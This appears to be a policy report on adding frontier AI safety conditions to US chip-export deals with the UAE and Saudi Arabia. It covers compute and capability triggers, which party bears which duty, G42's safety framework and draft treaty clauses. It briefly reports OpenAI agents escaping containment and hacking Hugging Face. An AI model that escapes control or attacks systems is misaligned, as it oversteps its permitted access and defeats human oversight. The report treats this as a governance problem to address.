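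Reinforcement learning is easy to count toward a ceiling but harder to cover in a ban on training. The chips do inference while the model attempts problems, and only adjusting the weights is training in the narrow sense, so an operator could describe most of the job as inference. The ban should therefore cover any inference whose results the developer uses to train a model.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a smaller one on the answers, so the smaller model benefits from computation that somebody else paid for. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. If the strong model is Chinese and open, a Gulf developer can at least estimate how much computation went into it. If it belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic, the figure is probably secret. A rule that counted all of the strong model's computation would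 also cover any small company that used a chatbot to write some of its training data. A workable compromise is to count the computation used to generate the answers, and to require notice whenever another company's model wrote more than a stated share of the training data.

A limit on training does not restrict how a developer uses a finished model. With more computation for each task, the model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best one. An operator with 35,000 chips could also run many copies of a permitted model at once. Only a cap on chips would restrict this kind of use, and it would have to be low enough to hurt ordinary customers too.

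### Triggers based on capability

A limit can instead depend on what a model can do. Developers' safety frameworks already work this way. A capability trigger doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, and it covers distilled or heavily post-trained models as readily as any other. A large but harmless model would not activate it.

Its main disadvantage is that nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a developer knows how much computation it plans to use before training starts. Evaluators have to test unfinished versions during the run, and a version that has had no reinforcement learning will usually perform worse than the finished model. They would need to give that version brief further training before testing it, or stop the run at a lower score to leave a margin.

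Model capabilities are also getting harder to measure, the evaluation group METR concludes in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Even so, the trigger should name the dangerous ability itself rather than substitute a general capability index for specific tests. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no index measures capability in equal units, as a thermometer does for temperature. That rules out a clause such as "no more than ten points better than the previous model". A simple pass mark would be less affected because it needs only a reliable ranking, but an index can rank a model highly for its mathematics when the danger lies in biology.

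The deal could also make an incident a trigger, for example by requiring a developer to pause training after its model escapes control. California's definition of an incident would be too narrow for this. When OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the attack did not meet its reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

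Computation and capability work best together, because computation is known early and capability is what matters. A drafter could write:

> A developer shall notify both governments at least 30 days before it starts using the exported chips for training that will take a model's total computation past 10²⁵ operations. This total includes every stage of the model's training, the computation used to produce any model it builds on, and the computation used to generate training data. The developer shall test the model for dangerous capabilities at 10²⁵ operations and each time the total triples. If an evaluator approved by both governments finds that the model could carry out a novel attack on a hardened network or substantially help someone make a mass-casualty weapon, the developer shall stop training it until the evaluator confirms that the model's weights are secure and its safeguards work.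 The governments shall review the 10²⁵ figure every six months and may agree at any time to apply this clause to a smaller model.

The last power has a precedent in the EU, which can designate smaller models directly if they pose a systemic risk, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

With 35,000 chips, the checkpoints would come after about 3, 10 and 30 days. A trial with human volunteers would take too long to run at each one, so evaluators would use quick automated tests and run a full trial only if the results were worrying. Training could continue in the meantime. The stop is temporary because a permanent one would hold G42 to a stricter standard than OpenAI. The governments would separately need a way to detect a developer that ignored the clause.

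### Why recipients would resist

Unlike testing and incident-reporting requirements, a working ceiling on training would stop a developer from building a frontier model. Gulf buyers could still get the chips, but they couldn't use them for the purpose many of them had in mind. According to Just Security, Gulf officials expected the 2025 deals to bring chips that would let G42 and Humain train their own frontier models. One Saudi-based executive described the region as the "third epicenter" of AI, after the United States and China.

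A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would not affect the UAE immediately. Another ninefold jump in computation, like the one from the first K2 to K2-V2, would take MBZUAI to roughly 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is still under the ceiling, but a second jump of that size would exceed it. Emirati negotiators planning beyond the next model would see this at once.

They would also look at their competitors. If American companies could train with 10²⁷ operations while Gulf companies had to stop at 10²⁶, the Gulf companies would be about 15 months behind at the sixfold rate of progress, even with equally good methods. The gap would grow as American training runs grew. To close it, negotiators could apply the ceiling to everyone on the site, but American companies could still train larger models in Texas.

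The UAE has already renounced one sensitive technology, uranium enrichment, and could still run reactors on imported fuel. It could similarly rent American models instead of training its own. But a reactor works the same whoever enriched its fuel, while the company that trains a model decides which languages it handles well, what it refuses to do and who may use it, and a state that wants a national model wants to make those decisions itself.

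Saudi Arabia might be more flexible. Its officials have turned toward applications, so Humain might accept a limit on training in exchange for more chips for inference. The UAE has more to lose, and American companies might take its side. If they do plan to train their largest models in Abu Dhabi by 2029, a limit on everyone at the site would stop them too, and they might persuade the White House to drop the demand before the UAE had to refuse it.

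## Choosing who is bound

A chip deal should divide its safety duties among several parties, because the party that knows most about a model is often the hardest to punish. The developer should do the testing, since it has the model. The operator should give notice of large training runs, since it knows how many chips each customer has rented. The host government should write both duties into its own law so that they still apply if a company changes owners. Binding only American cloud companies would be simpler and might cover four-fifths of the UAE's chips, but it would leave out the chips that G42 and Humain control.

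### Who does what at the main sites

Stargate UAE's partners announced in May 2025 that G42 would build the site and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. OpenAI would be both an operator and a developer there, so a drafter could easily identify a party to bind. At the earlier ratio of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, the first 200 megawatts would power about 70,000 chips.

Ownership is less clear. Press reports said G42 would get a fifth of the UAE's chips and American companies the rest. But Just Security pointed out in 2025 that G42 might own the whole cluster and give American companies the exclusive right to rent their portion. It was also unclear what part G42 would play in managing chips it didn't own. In September 2025, Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* reported that Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were negotiating to become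 tenants of the wider campus, but that none had signed. All five are now on the approved list, which lets them receive chips but doesn't mean they have rented space.

Microsoft runs its own chips in the UAE and sells cloud services on them, including access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2025 it announced another 200 megawatts of capacity, in buildings supplied by Khazna, a G42 subsidiary. Khazna would control building access, power and cooling, while Microsoft would control the computing. The UAE list in the Federal Register extends each American company's approval to its subsidiaries, but it doesn't do the same for G42 and doesn't name Khazna. On a plain reading, Khazna can house Microsoft's chips but would need a license to buy its own.

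In Saudi Arabia, Humain's role changes from project to project. Under plans from November 2025, AWS would manage up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh, and Humain would build a data center of about 500 megawatts for xAI. AWS would be an operator with many customers, while xAI would be a developer using the site for its own models. The National reported that Humain's October 2026 expansion sets aside 50 megawatts for an unnamed US customer. That is enough power for about 17,500 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 66 days at the efficiency assumed earlier. BIS can ask who the customer is before it licenses the chips, but outsiders can't tell whether the customer trains models, resells computing or runs some other business, such as an online shop.

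### Developers

Only the developer knows how it trained a model, how much computation earlier versions used and what its own tests found. It can also stop a training run. It therefore makes sense to give the developer the duties of testing and pausing.

Reaching the developer by law is harder. OpenAI and xAI have frontier safety duties under California law and, for models they sell in the European Union, under EU law. A start-up from a friendly country that rents chips in Abu Dhabi may have no such duties at home. Export law can reach it indirectly, because the EAR also penalize anyone who causes or aids another party's violation, as Morgan Lewis notes. If the start-up lied about the size of its training run and caused the operator to breach a notice requirement, BIS could pursue the start-up too.

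A developer with no American business might ignore a fine from BIS, but it would care a great deal about losing access to its chips halfway through a training run. The operator can cut off that access immediately if the contract allows it. The threat is much weaker once training ends and the developer has copied the weights elsewhere, so the developer should have to finish its main tests before it moves the weights off the site.

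### Local operators

Core42 and Humain can see which customers rent their chips, how many they rent and for how long, which is enough to police a threshold without reading anybody's code. If a customer rents 10,000 GB300s for 30 days, the chips could perform about 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 2.6 × 10²⁵ at 40 percent efficiency. The operator therefore knows that the customer could have passed 10²⁵ operations, but it has to ask whether the customer was training one model, training twenty small ones or answering questions from the public.

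The November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on rentals to Chinese companies already binds whoever holds the chips. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. BIS says the duty falls on the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". A safety clause should be more specific about who has the duty, because three companies that share it can each assume that another has filed the notice.

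Local operators have a lot to lose. BIS can let G42's approved status expire, refuse Humain's next license or put either company on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods. G42 has reason to take the last threat seriously because, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, the US government had previously considered listing it over its ties to Chinese companies.

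The same report questions whether American officials would carry out such threats. It says that Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, bought 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the president's inauguration. The report is partisan. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* also covers the purchase and notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. But a duty that only the executive branch can enforce is weaker if Congress suspects the executive has a reason to be lenient. Sending the relevant congressional committees a copy of each breach notice would help.

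### American operators

The US government can enforce obligations on Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle through their headquarters, executives and bank accounts as well as their chips. Under ECRA, deliberate violations are crimes, and civil penalties can be up to twice the value of the transaction, or potentially billions of dollars for a large cluster.

These companies also have the staff for the work. Traditional technology giants such as Microsoft have extensive compliance experience, according to Just Security. TNW reported that Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42, an Emirati company, gave it the right to audit how G42 used Microsoft's technology. Giving notice of a large training run would add little to what Microsoft's compliance department already does.

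The main objection is that an American operator may know little more about a customer's model than Core42 would. Cloud customers encrypt their data, and many would leave a provider that insisted on inspecting their work. Microsoft could report that a customer had rented enough chips to train a frontier model, but it could not say whether the model was dangerous, so the developer would still have to test it.

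Locally owned chips are a bigger gap. A duty that bound only American operators would not cover a large training run on G42's own chips. It might even make such runs more likely, because a customer who disliked Microsoft's questions could rent from Core42 on the same campus. American companies would then lose business to a competitor with fewer rules, which would give them good grounds to lobby against the clause.

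An American operator can also face conflicting orders. If a UAE ministry used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a secret project, the US government might require Microsoft to report an incident that the UAE government forbade it to disclose. The two governments have to resolve such conflicts in the agreement, because a company can't.

### Host governments

The UAE and Saudi Arabia can make rules for every company on their territory, including foreign ones. They can enter buildings, demand records and cut off electricity. Only they can bind their own agencies, including the UAE's armed forces.

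A duty in national law also lasts longer than one in a company's approval. It still applies if G42 sells a data center, if Oracle leaves Stargate UAE or if a new administration in Washington repeals the chip rules. Just Security warned that Gulf states might try to seize the chips if AI became important enough to them. An American operator that lost control of the site could do little to meet its duty. The UAE's own promise would still apply, although a government that had just seized a data center might not honor it.

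Washington has limited ways to enforce a promise by another state. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally prevents American courts from hearing suits against foreign governments, with exceptions for commercial activity and for governments that waive their immunity. State-owned companies have less protection. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a company has the state's immunity only if the state itself owns most of its shares. Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, so it probably would not have immunity if a court treated the fund as separate from the state.

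BIS can stop chip shipments without suing anyone, so immunity is less of an obstacle than it appears. BIS could also move the UAE back to a less favored country group, as it has already threatened to do to countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. But these measures would punish everyone in the country, including American companies that had obeyed the rules, so an administration would hesitate to use them over one missing incident report.

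Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Sheikh Tahnoon is both the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, and Senate Banking Democrats say he also owns and controls the investment company MGX. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain and the fund that owns it. He also chairs SDAIA, the authority most likely to regulate Humain. An SDAIA official who wanted to penalize Humain would be acting against a company that their own chairman also chairs. Officials with little experience of testing frontier models would find it especially hard to insist on a penalty. This is another reason to send incident reports to both governments at once.

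A host government also has less power over computers its companies deploy abroad. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that G42 has signed an agreement to deploy a supercomputer in India with chips from the American company Cerebras. Emirati law would not automatically apply to that machine, but a condition on G42 itself could cover it.

One proposal, a "data embassy", would transfer some of the host's power to Washington by putting data in a Gulf data center under US jurisdiction. According to Just Security, it was unclear whether US officials had adopted the idea or whether local partners would accept it. To support a safety duty, the arrangement would have to cover training runs and model weights explicitly.

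| Party | What it sees and controls | Law that reaches it | Sanction that would hurt | Duties that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host government | Buildings, power, imports and its own agencies | The agreement; US courts only in exceptional cases | Fewer chips or a less favored export status | Passing and enforcing the law; reporting incidents on government systems |
| Local operator | Customers, chip counts and rental periods | Host law; US export rules that follow the chips | Loss of approved status or the next license | Notice of large runs; filing incident reports; putting duties in customer contracts |
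| American cloud operator | The same, at the sites it runs | US law and host law | Fines and prosecution at home | The same as for a local operator |
| Developer | The model, its training and its test results | Its home country's law; its contract with the operator; US export rules if it causes a breach | Loss of computing | Testing; pausing; alerting the operator to incidents |

### If G42 becomes an American company

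The July rule gave G42 and Core42 until April 2027 to become US companies. Within days, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. TNW later described a Bloomberg report of exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Setting up a new company in the United States was another option, and G42 had made no final decision.

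Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a board seat. The private equity firm Silver Lake is also a shareholder, and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, is an investor. American investment alone has evidently not been enough for Washington, which now seems to want American ownership. The legal effect of that change would depend on how G42 arranged it.

- *American investors buy most of the shares in the existing company.* G42 would still be a company formed under Emirati law. The EAR define a corporate "U.S. person" by where the company was formed, so a change of shareholders would not make G42 one. The new owners could still order it to cooperate with BIS.
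- *A new American parent company takes over the whole group.* US authorities could demand the parent's records and prosecute its executives. Its subsidiaries in Abu Dhabi would also remain subject to Emirati law.
- *A new American company takes only the chips and data centers.* Washington would gain a firm hold on the operator, but any part of G42 that develops models could remain Emirati. A testing duty on the new company would then miss the developer.

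None of these changes would create a frontier safety obligation, because federal law doesn't impose one on American companies either, but they would make one easier to enforce. They could also ease the conflict of interest in Abu Dhabi, since an Emirati regulator would be policing a company owned mostly by foreigners. But if Sheikh Tahnoon remained chairman or Emirati shareholders kept special voting rights, control might not change much.

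The change could also widen G42's access to chips. With its headquarters in the United States, G42 might be able to use the November rule's exemption for American companies to expand in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. A safety condition should therefore apply at every site the company runs with American chips.

The American companies' entries on the approved list have no expiry date, so if G42 got an entry of the same kind, Washington would lose its regular chance to renegotiate. BIS could still amend the list whenever it likes, so TNW went too far in arguing that American ownership would turn a temporary license into a property right. BIS should write any safety terms into the new entry when it accepts G42 as American. It should also define a US company, and a reasonable definition would require an American parent company, American control of a majority of votes and BIS access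 to records in Abu Dhabi.

### One training run with four parties

In the earlier example, a start-up rented 50,000 chips in Abu Dhabi and trained a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen. Suppose the start-up is Canadian, an Abu Dhabi investment company owns the chips, and an American cloud company on the approved list operates them. The host state is the UAE.

The investment company that owns the chips is not on the list, so its supplier needed a license. The supplier had to pass BIS's conditions on to the owner and to the cloud company, which is an end user. The owner leased out the chips and now only collects rent. If BIS had imposed a safety condition on the owner alone, it would have bound the party least able to carry it out.

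When the start-up asks to rent the chips, the cloud company has to check for Chinese ownership. It finds none, and the November rule requires nothing more. If the chips are GB300s, the run passes 10²⁵ operations on the third day and 10²⁶ on the twenty-fourth. The cloud company could work this out from the rental records, but nobody requires it to tell either government. The UAE can see that the building uses a lot of electricity, but that is normal for a data center.

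After four months the start-up copies the weights to Montreal. It needs no license because BIS has removed its control on weights. Emirati officials no longer have a copy on their territory, and the cloud company has no account to suspend. The start-up then publishes the model. European law would apply if it offered the model in Europe, but the weights would already be public.

| Stage | Duty under the current chip rules | Duty a safety clause could add | What would still be missing |
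|---|---|---|---|
| Owner obtains the chips | Conditions of the license | Lease them only to an operator that has accepted the clause | Chips delivered before the clause took effect, unless it covers them |
| Cloud company rents them out | Check for Chinese customers and owners | Notify both governments before a large run | Computation the developer has already done elsewhere |
| Start-up trains the model | None on safety | Test at 10²⁵ operations and each time the total triples | Anything the tests fail to detect |
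| Weights leave the UAE | None | Finish the tests first | A secret copy |
| Start-up publishes the model | None | Send the results to both governments first | A strong penalty if the start-up no longer needs the chips |
| Somebody misuses the model | None | Report the incident | Evidence, since nobody hosts the model |

A contract could fill part of the gap at publication. The cloud company could hold a large deposit until the start-up had sent in its results, and both governments could bar a developer that broke its promise from renting American chips at any site covered by the deal. These measures would give a start-up a reason to comply if it wanted to train another model, but not if it planned to close after publishing.

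Splitting the run would create another gap. The start-up could do half the training in Abu Dhabi, then move the unfinished model to a data center in another country and finish it there. The November rule's method of adding up linked sites would not help, because the two sites would share only a customer. Each operator would see only half the run. Only the developer would know the total, so it should have to declare any earlier computation when it rents the chips, and a false declaration should count as a breach.

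### Dividing the duties in the text

The clause should define an operator by what it does, because ownership and nationality can change during a project:

> "Operator" means the company that decides which customers may use the chips, whether or not it owns them. A customer that rents the computing to others is also an operator. The operator shall notify both governments of large training runs, file incident reports, and require its customers by contract to meet the developer's duties. The developer shall declare all earlier computation on the model, complete the required tests before moving the weights off the site, and tell the operator at once about any incident. The owner shall not give an operator control of the chips until that operator has accepted these duties. The host government shall write these duties into its law within twelve months and apply them to its own agencies. A change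 in any company's owner or nationality does not end these duties.

At Stargate UAE, OpenAI could have the duties of both an operator and a developer. OpenAI and Oracle are both operators there, so the governments would have to ask which of them decides who uses each part of the cluster. In the new Saudi expansion, Humain would probably be the operator of the 50 megawatts for the unnamed American customer. If that customer resold the computing, it would become an operator too and would have to give notice of its own customers' large runs.

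The twelve-month delay is risky because many chips could arrive before the law is in place. BIS can reduce this risk by putting the operator's duties into Humain's next license and the UAE approvals, including those for the American companies. The duties would then bind the companies while the two Gulf governments draft their legislation.

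## Judging company clauses as a substitute

Companies have promised more about frontier safety in the Gulf than governments have. G42's framework includes a rule for pausing work on a dangerous model, and no published agreement between the US and the UAE contains anything like it. But G42 can rewrite its own rule. Its agreement with Microsoft is binding, though the companies have published only descriptions of it. Neither the framework nor the agreement can replace a state obligation, although the framework would make a good first draft of one.

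### The Microsoft-G42 agreement

Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is between two companies, Microsoft and G42. They made it in April 2024, alongside Microsoft's investment in G42, an Emirati group. Microsoft (2024) called it the first binding agreement of its kind and said the companies had developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. In November 2025, Microsoft said the companies had also consulted Democrats and Republicans in Congress and changed the text in response.

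Both companies must meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection and responsible AI, and customer checks. The standard for export controls is public American law, but the standard for responsible AI is unclear. Federal law does not require tests for dangerous capabilities, so G42 could meet every mandatory US standard without running any. The full text may define a stricter standard.

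Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) shows more clearly what G42 took on. Under the partnership and its commitments to the two governments, G42 was adopting Microsoft's own responsible AI policies. These call for safety and cybersecurity plans when training and deploying models, and for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The training plans come closest to a frontier safety obligation. But Microsoft did not mention tests of how much a model could help someone make a pathogen, and a developer can harden a model against attackers without running such tests.

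Microsoft wrote that the two governments provided "support and oversight". A compliance committee from the two companies meets every quarter, and their teams review progress weekly. In these announcements, Microsoft did not say what happens after a breach or whether a government can enforce the agreement. A contract can let an outsider enforce it, and this one may. If it doesn't, only Microsoft can hold G42 to it. Emirati oversight is weaker still because the UAE's national security adviser oversees G42, as Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) noted.

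By September 2024 the companies had made real changes, mostly in security. G42 and its affiliates had a policy of not doing business with anyone on the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists of restricted foreign parties. G42 was also moving its older cloud systems to Microsoft's Azure.

In February 2025 the two companies and MBZUAI founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation, a research body in Abu Dhabi. The Abu Dhabi Media Office describes its work as research on ethical AI development and cooperation on technology governance. The foundation could help train Emirati testers, but it puts no duties on its founders. G42 calls it independent of its founders, but it appears to be the center that Microsoft and G42 announced the previous September as jointly funded. If negotiators apply BIS's independence rules for chip-testing laboratories to model evaluators,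 the foundation could not evaluate G42's models while G42 helps pay for it.

### From Seoul to G42's own framework

G42 made its first public promise about catastrophic risk at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists two signatories from the UAE, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the research body behind the Falcon models.

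The signatories, who later numbered twenty, agreed to assess their models for severe risks and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their most demanding promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. As written, this is stricter than anything in American law. But each company sets its own thresholds, and could set them so high that it never has to stop developing or deploying a model.

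Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published the safety framework they promised. One of them was TII, though this matters less while TII concentrates on small models. MBZUAI, Humain and Oracle did not sign. MBZUAI trains the UAE's strongest models, yet it had promised less at Seoul than a company that may mostly rent out chips.

G42 did publish a framework, in February 2025, after working on it with METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among twelve such documents, with those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. G42's framework has two thresholds:

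- *Biology.* A model could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or could help design a new and substantially more damaging one.
- *Cyberattack.* A model could automate powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage.

G42 starts with inexpensive tests, such as public sets of biology questions and hacking problems. If the results cannot rule out a dangerous ability, it moves on to more thorough tests. Testers then fine-tune the model, give it tools and try to overcome its refusals to avoid underestimating it. They may test an Arabic or Hindi model in its own language, which an American evaluator could easily forget. For biology, the most ambitious option is a laboratory trial with human participants.

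G42 must have two kinds of protection ready before a model reaches either threshold. Its safeguards should stop even a determined user from reliably getting weapons advice, and its security should make it highly unlikely that criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups could obtain the weights. G42 must restrict the model's release if the safeguards fall short, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if the security does. The security rule also implies that G42 cannot publish the weights of a model that crosses a threshold, since anyone could then obtain them.

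*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24 percent, behind Anthropic with 34 percent and OpenAI with 33 percent. SaferAI, which produced the study, discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so the ranking deserves some caution. The study's criticisms of that framework are more useful because SaferAI had less reason to invent them.

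G42's framework sets no score at which a model moves from the initial tests to the deeper ones. If a model answered 70 percent of the biology questions correctly, G42's staff could run the deeper tests or skip them without breaking the framework. G42 also seeks outside advice only "as deemed appropriate". It has not defined the measures in its highest levels of protection, and it treats autonomous operation as a danger it may add later. Stelling and colleagues also marked G42 down because weak safeguards lead only to a restricted release rather than a pause. That seems too harsh, because weak safeguards matter mainly once people use the model, whereas a thief can take poorly protected weights at any time.

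### What G42 has carried out

The framework depends heavily on people inside the company. When G42 announced it, the company named four leaders of its Frontier AI Governance Board: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI. G42 reports on the capabilities of its most advanced models at least every six months, but sends the reports to this board and to its senior executives. To balance this, it promised an annual outside review and a public transparency report.

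G42 planned to set up its governance and basic security in the first six months and to expand red teaming and monitoring in the next six. The first edition of its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) came out eight months after the framework. By then G42 had a register of all the models it was developing, an anonymous hotline run by another company, and a committee for frontier models and sensitive uses. It had given 92 percent of its full-time employees basic training in AI risks.

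Other parts were late or unfinished. The executive council, G42's highest body for responsible AI, had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had yet to do much. G42 was still introducing its procedures for reporting AI incidents and wrote about external audits in the future tense. It described benchmarks for Arabic and for medical models but gave no results for its biology or cyberattack thresholds. G42 may have done much of this in 2026. It has promised to update the report every year, so a negotiator can check the latest edition for a completed audit.

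According to the report, a business leader who expects to depart from G42's responsible AI policy can ask for advance approval, and G42 may grant a temporary exception. The frontier framework is one of the initiatives under that policy, so G42 could presumably grant exceptions to it too. Large companies often need such a process, but G42 does not have to tell anyone outside the company when it grants an exception.

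### The American partners' promises

OpenAI, Amazon and xAI signed the Seoul commitments and have company-wide frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored Amazon's framework at 18 percent and xAI's at 16 percent. The frameworks should apply to models the companies train in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh as much as to those they train in Texas.

Company clauses do much less about other developers' models than about the companies' own. Amazon's framework covers frontier models "developed by Amazon", so its thresholds would not apply if a customer trained a dangerous model on the chips that Amazon plans to manage in Riyadh.

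The contracts for Stargate UAE and Humain's projects with AWS and xAI may contain safety terms. American officials should ask the companies for those terms before drafting anything, because OpenAI or Humain would struggle to call a term unworkable after accepting it.

### Applying five tests

A company's promise can substitute for a state obligation only if it addresses catastrophic risk and is specific enough for someone to recognize a breach. An outsider must be able to check it, and somebody with a reason to act must be able to enforce it. It must also survive a change of owner or partner.

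| Promise | Specific? | About catastrophic risk? | Can an outsider check it? | Who can enforce it? | Survives a change of owner or partner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-G42 agreement | Partly; only its subjects are public | Not evident from the descriptions | Mostly through the companies' own accounts | The two companies; no government right announced | Depends on unpublished terms |
| Responsible AI Future Foundation | No | Only through its research | Its published work | Nobody | It could continue, but it carries no duties |
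| Seoul commitments | Partly; each company sets its thresholds | Yes | Whether a framework exists, but not whether the company follows it | Nobody | Only if the new owner agrees |
| G42's framework | Mostly; clear steps but no trigger scores | Yes, for biology and cyberattack | Not without test results or an audit | G42's own managers | New owners could rewrite it |
| OpenAI, Amazon and xAI frameworks | Varies | Yes | Partly, through published test results | California, for large developers; the EU, for models sold there | Follows the developer and not the site |

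No promise in the table passes all five tests. The American frameworks do best on enforcement, but only because California and the EU have passed laws. G42's framework is the most useful of the Emirati promises. If American investors take over the company, however, they might keep the framework or replace it with a weaker one, and neither government has a published right to object.

### The case for relying on companies

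The best argument for company clauses is that they already exist. Microsoft and G42 had a binding agreement 13 months before their governments announced a framework. G42 published thresholds nine months after signing a general pledge in Seoul. Two governments could easily take that long to set up negotiations.

Companies can also go into technical detail that diplomats would avoid, and update it without reopening a treaty. G42's framework names particular biology and hacking benchmarks. When those become too easy, its staff can replace them the same week.

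Commercial pressure can be strong, too. G42 chose Microsoft as its preferred cloud provider and has moved important systems to Azure, so Microsoft could hurt it quickly by withdrawing service. Company safeguards have also helped bring chips to the UAE. Under President Biden, Microsoft obtained licenses that let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there, and in September 2025 it obtained licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400. Microsoft credited the earlier licenses largely to its work on meeting their security conditions. Its president, Brad Smith, said in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* that this work would make it easier for other cloud companies to expand in the UAE.

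The licenses also show the limits of relying on companies. Microsoft did that work because the Commerce Department would not otherwise have let it ship the chips, and the work covered cybersecurity because that was what the department had asked for. If the department had also asked for model testing in the same licenses, Microsoft would presumably have worked on that too.

Without a government behind it, a company has little reason to punish a valuable partner. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and the end of 2029, including its stake in G42. If G42 skipped a biology test, Microsoft could protest in the compliance committee, but a public dispute would endanger its investment. Microsoft could also waive the breach, and the public might never find out.

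Companies also weaken their own promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyberattack in July 2025. The final framework, released in August, left those thresholds out. Even Anthropic, which scored highest, relaxed a security standard one week before releasing a model that had to meet it. There may have been good reasons for both changes, but a public authority could at least have asked what they were.

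The most important gap is that company commitments may not cover tenants, the companies that rent computing power. The Abu Dhabi start-up in the example, whose model can coach a novice through making a pathogen, did not sign the Seoul commitments, and G42's framework covers only G42's own models. The same would be true if the start-up had rented from Amazon. Under the Microsoft-G42 agreement, a provider would check the start-up's identity and find a respectable company from a friendly country. The model would therefore still end up online even if every company in the example kept its promises.

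G42 already uses contract terms that could help close this gap. When it supplies models to others, it attaches what it calls flow-down requirements, which can limit how the customer uses a model or require the customer to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Core42 could add a similar term to its chip rental contracts, requiring large customers to test the models they train. But it has little reason to go first while a neighboring operator has no such requirement.

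### Turning a company promise into a state obligation

A company clause can serve as a first draft when both governments can read it, it has a definite trigger and consequence, and the company has followed it long enough for officials to see how it works. Other companies should also be able to follow it.

The Microsoft-G42 agreement fails on the first point for anyone outside the two companies and the officials they consulted. The governments could ask the companies to publish the agreement's responsible AI section without the commercial terms. If that section requires safety tests during training, it would be the better draft, because G42 has already accepted it as binding.

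Until then, G42's framework is the best candidate. Its pause rule has a trigger and a consequence, and G42 would find it hard to object to terms it wrote itself. Officials can also check whether the framework works, because G42 has had it for 22 months and should have written at least three of its six-monthly reports. BIS could ask for these reports before deciding on G42's status next April. The governments can build on the framework if the reports contain real test results. If G42 never wrote them, the governments should start with the separate testing clause instead of relying on the company's procedures.

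A chip deal could borrow California's method of holding a developer to its own framework, while stopping G42 from lowering its standards later:

> G42 shall follow its Frontier AI Safety Framework, as it stands on the date of this agreement, for every model that G42 or a company it controls trains. G42 may strengthen the framework but shall not weaken it or grant an exception without both governments' written consent. Before each test, G42 shall record the result that would require further testing or protection. It shall send both governments its six-monthly capability reports and the findings of its annual external audit within 14 days of their completion. If G42 restricts a release or pauses development under the framework, it shall tell both governments within 72 hours. These duties continue if G42's owners or partners change.

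The sentence on recording results in advance addresses the missing trigger scores and still lets evaluators change their tests. BIS could enforce the clause through G42's approved status, but the clause would not cover MBZUAI or the customers who rent G42's chips. The duties that apply to every developer on the site would have to cover them.

Saudi Arabia needs a version without G42's name on it, since Humain would probably resent following a competitor's policy. Drafters could take the thresholds and the pause rule from G42 and fill the gaps from other companies. For example, the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed commits the company to a third-party compliance review every year and schedules tests by both elapsed time and growth in computing. They calculated that a company combining the best existing version of every element would score 54 percent, more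 than twice G42's result. Humain then couldn't object that no developer had ever promised what Washington was asking for.

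## Checking compliance and responding to a breach

BIS can check whether chips are where they should be, although the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how long that can take. BIS's usual checks on chips and customers would not show what a model trained on the chips can do. Somebody has to read the operator's records of training jobs and test the model to learn that. Penalties work best before the chips arrive, so each shipment should depend on the safety reports from the period before it.

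### What inspectors can see

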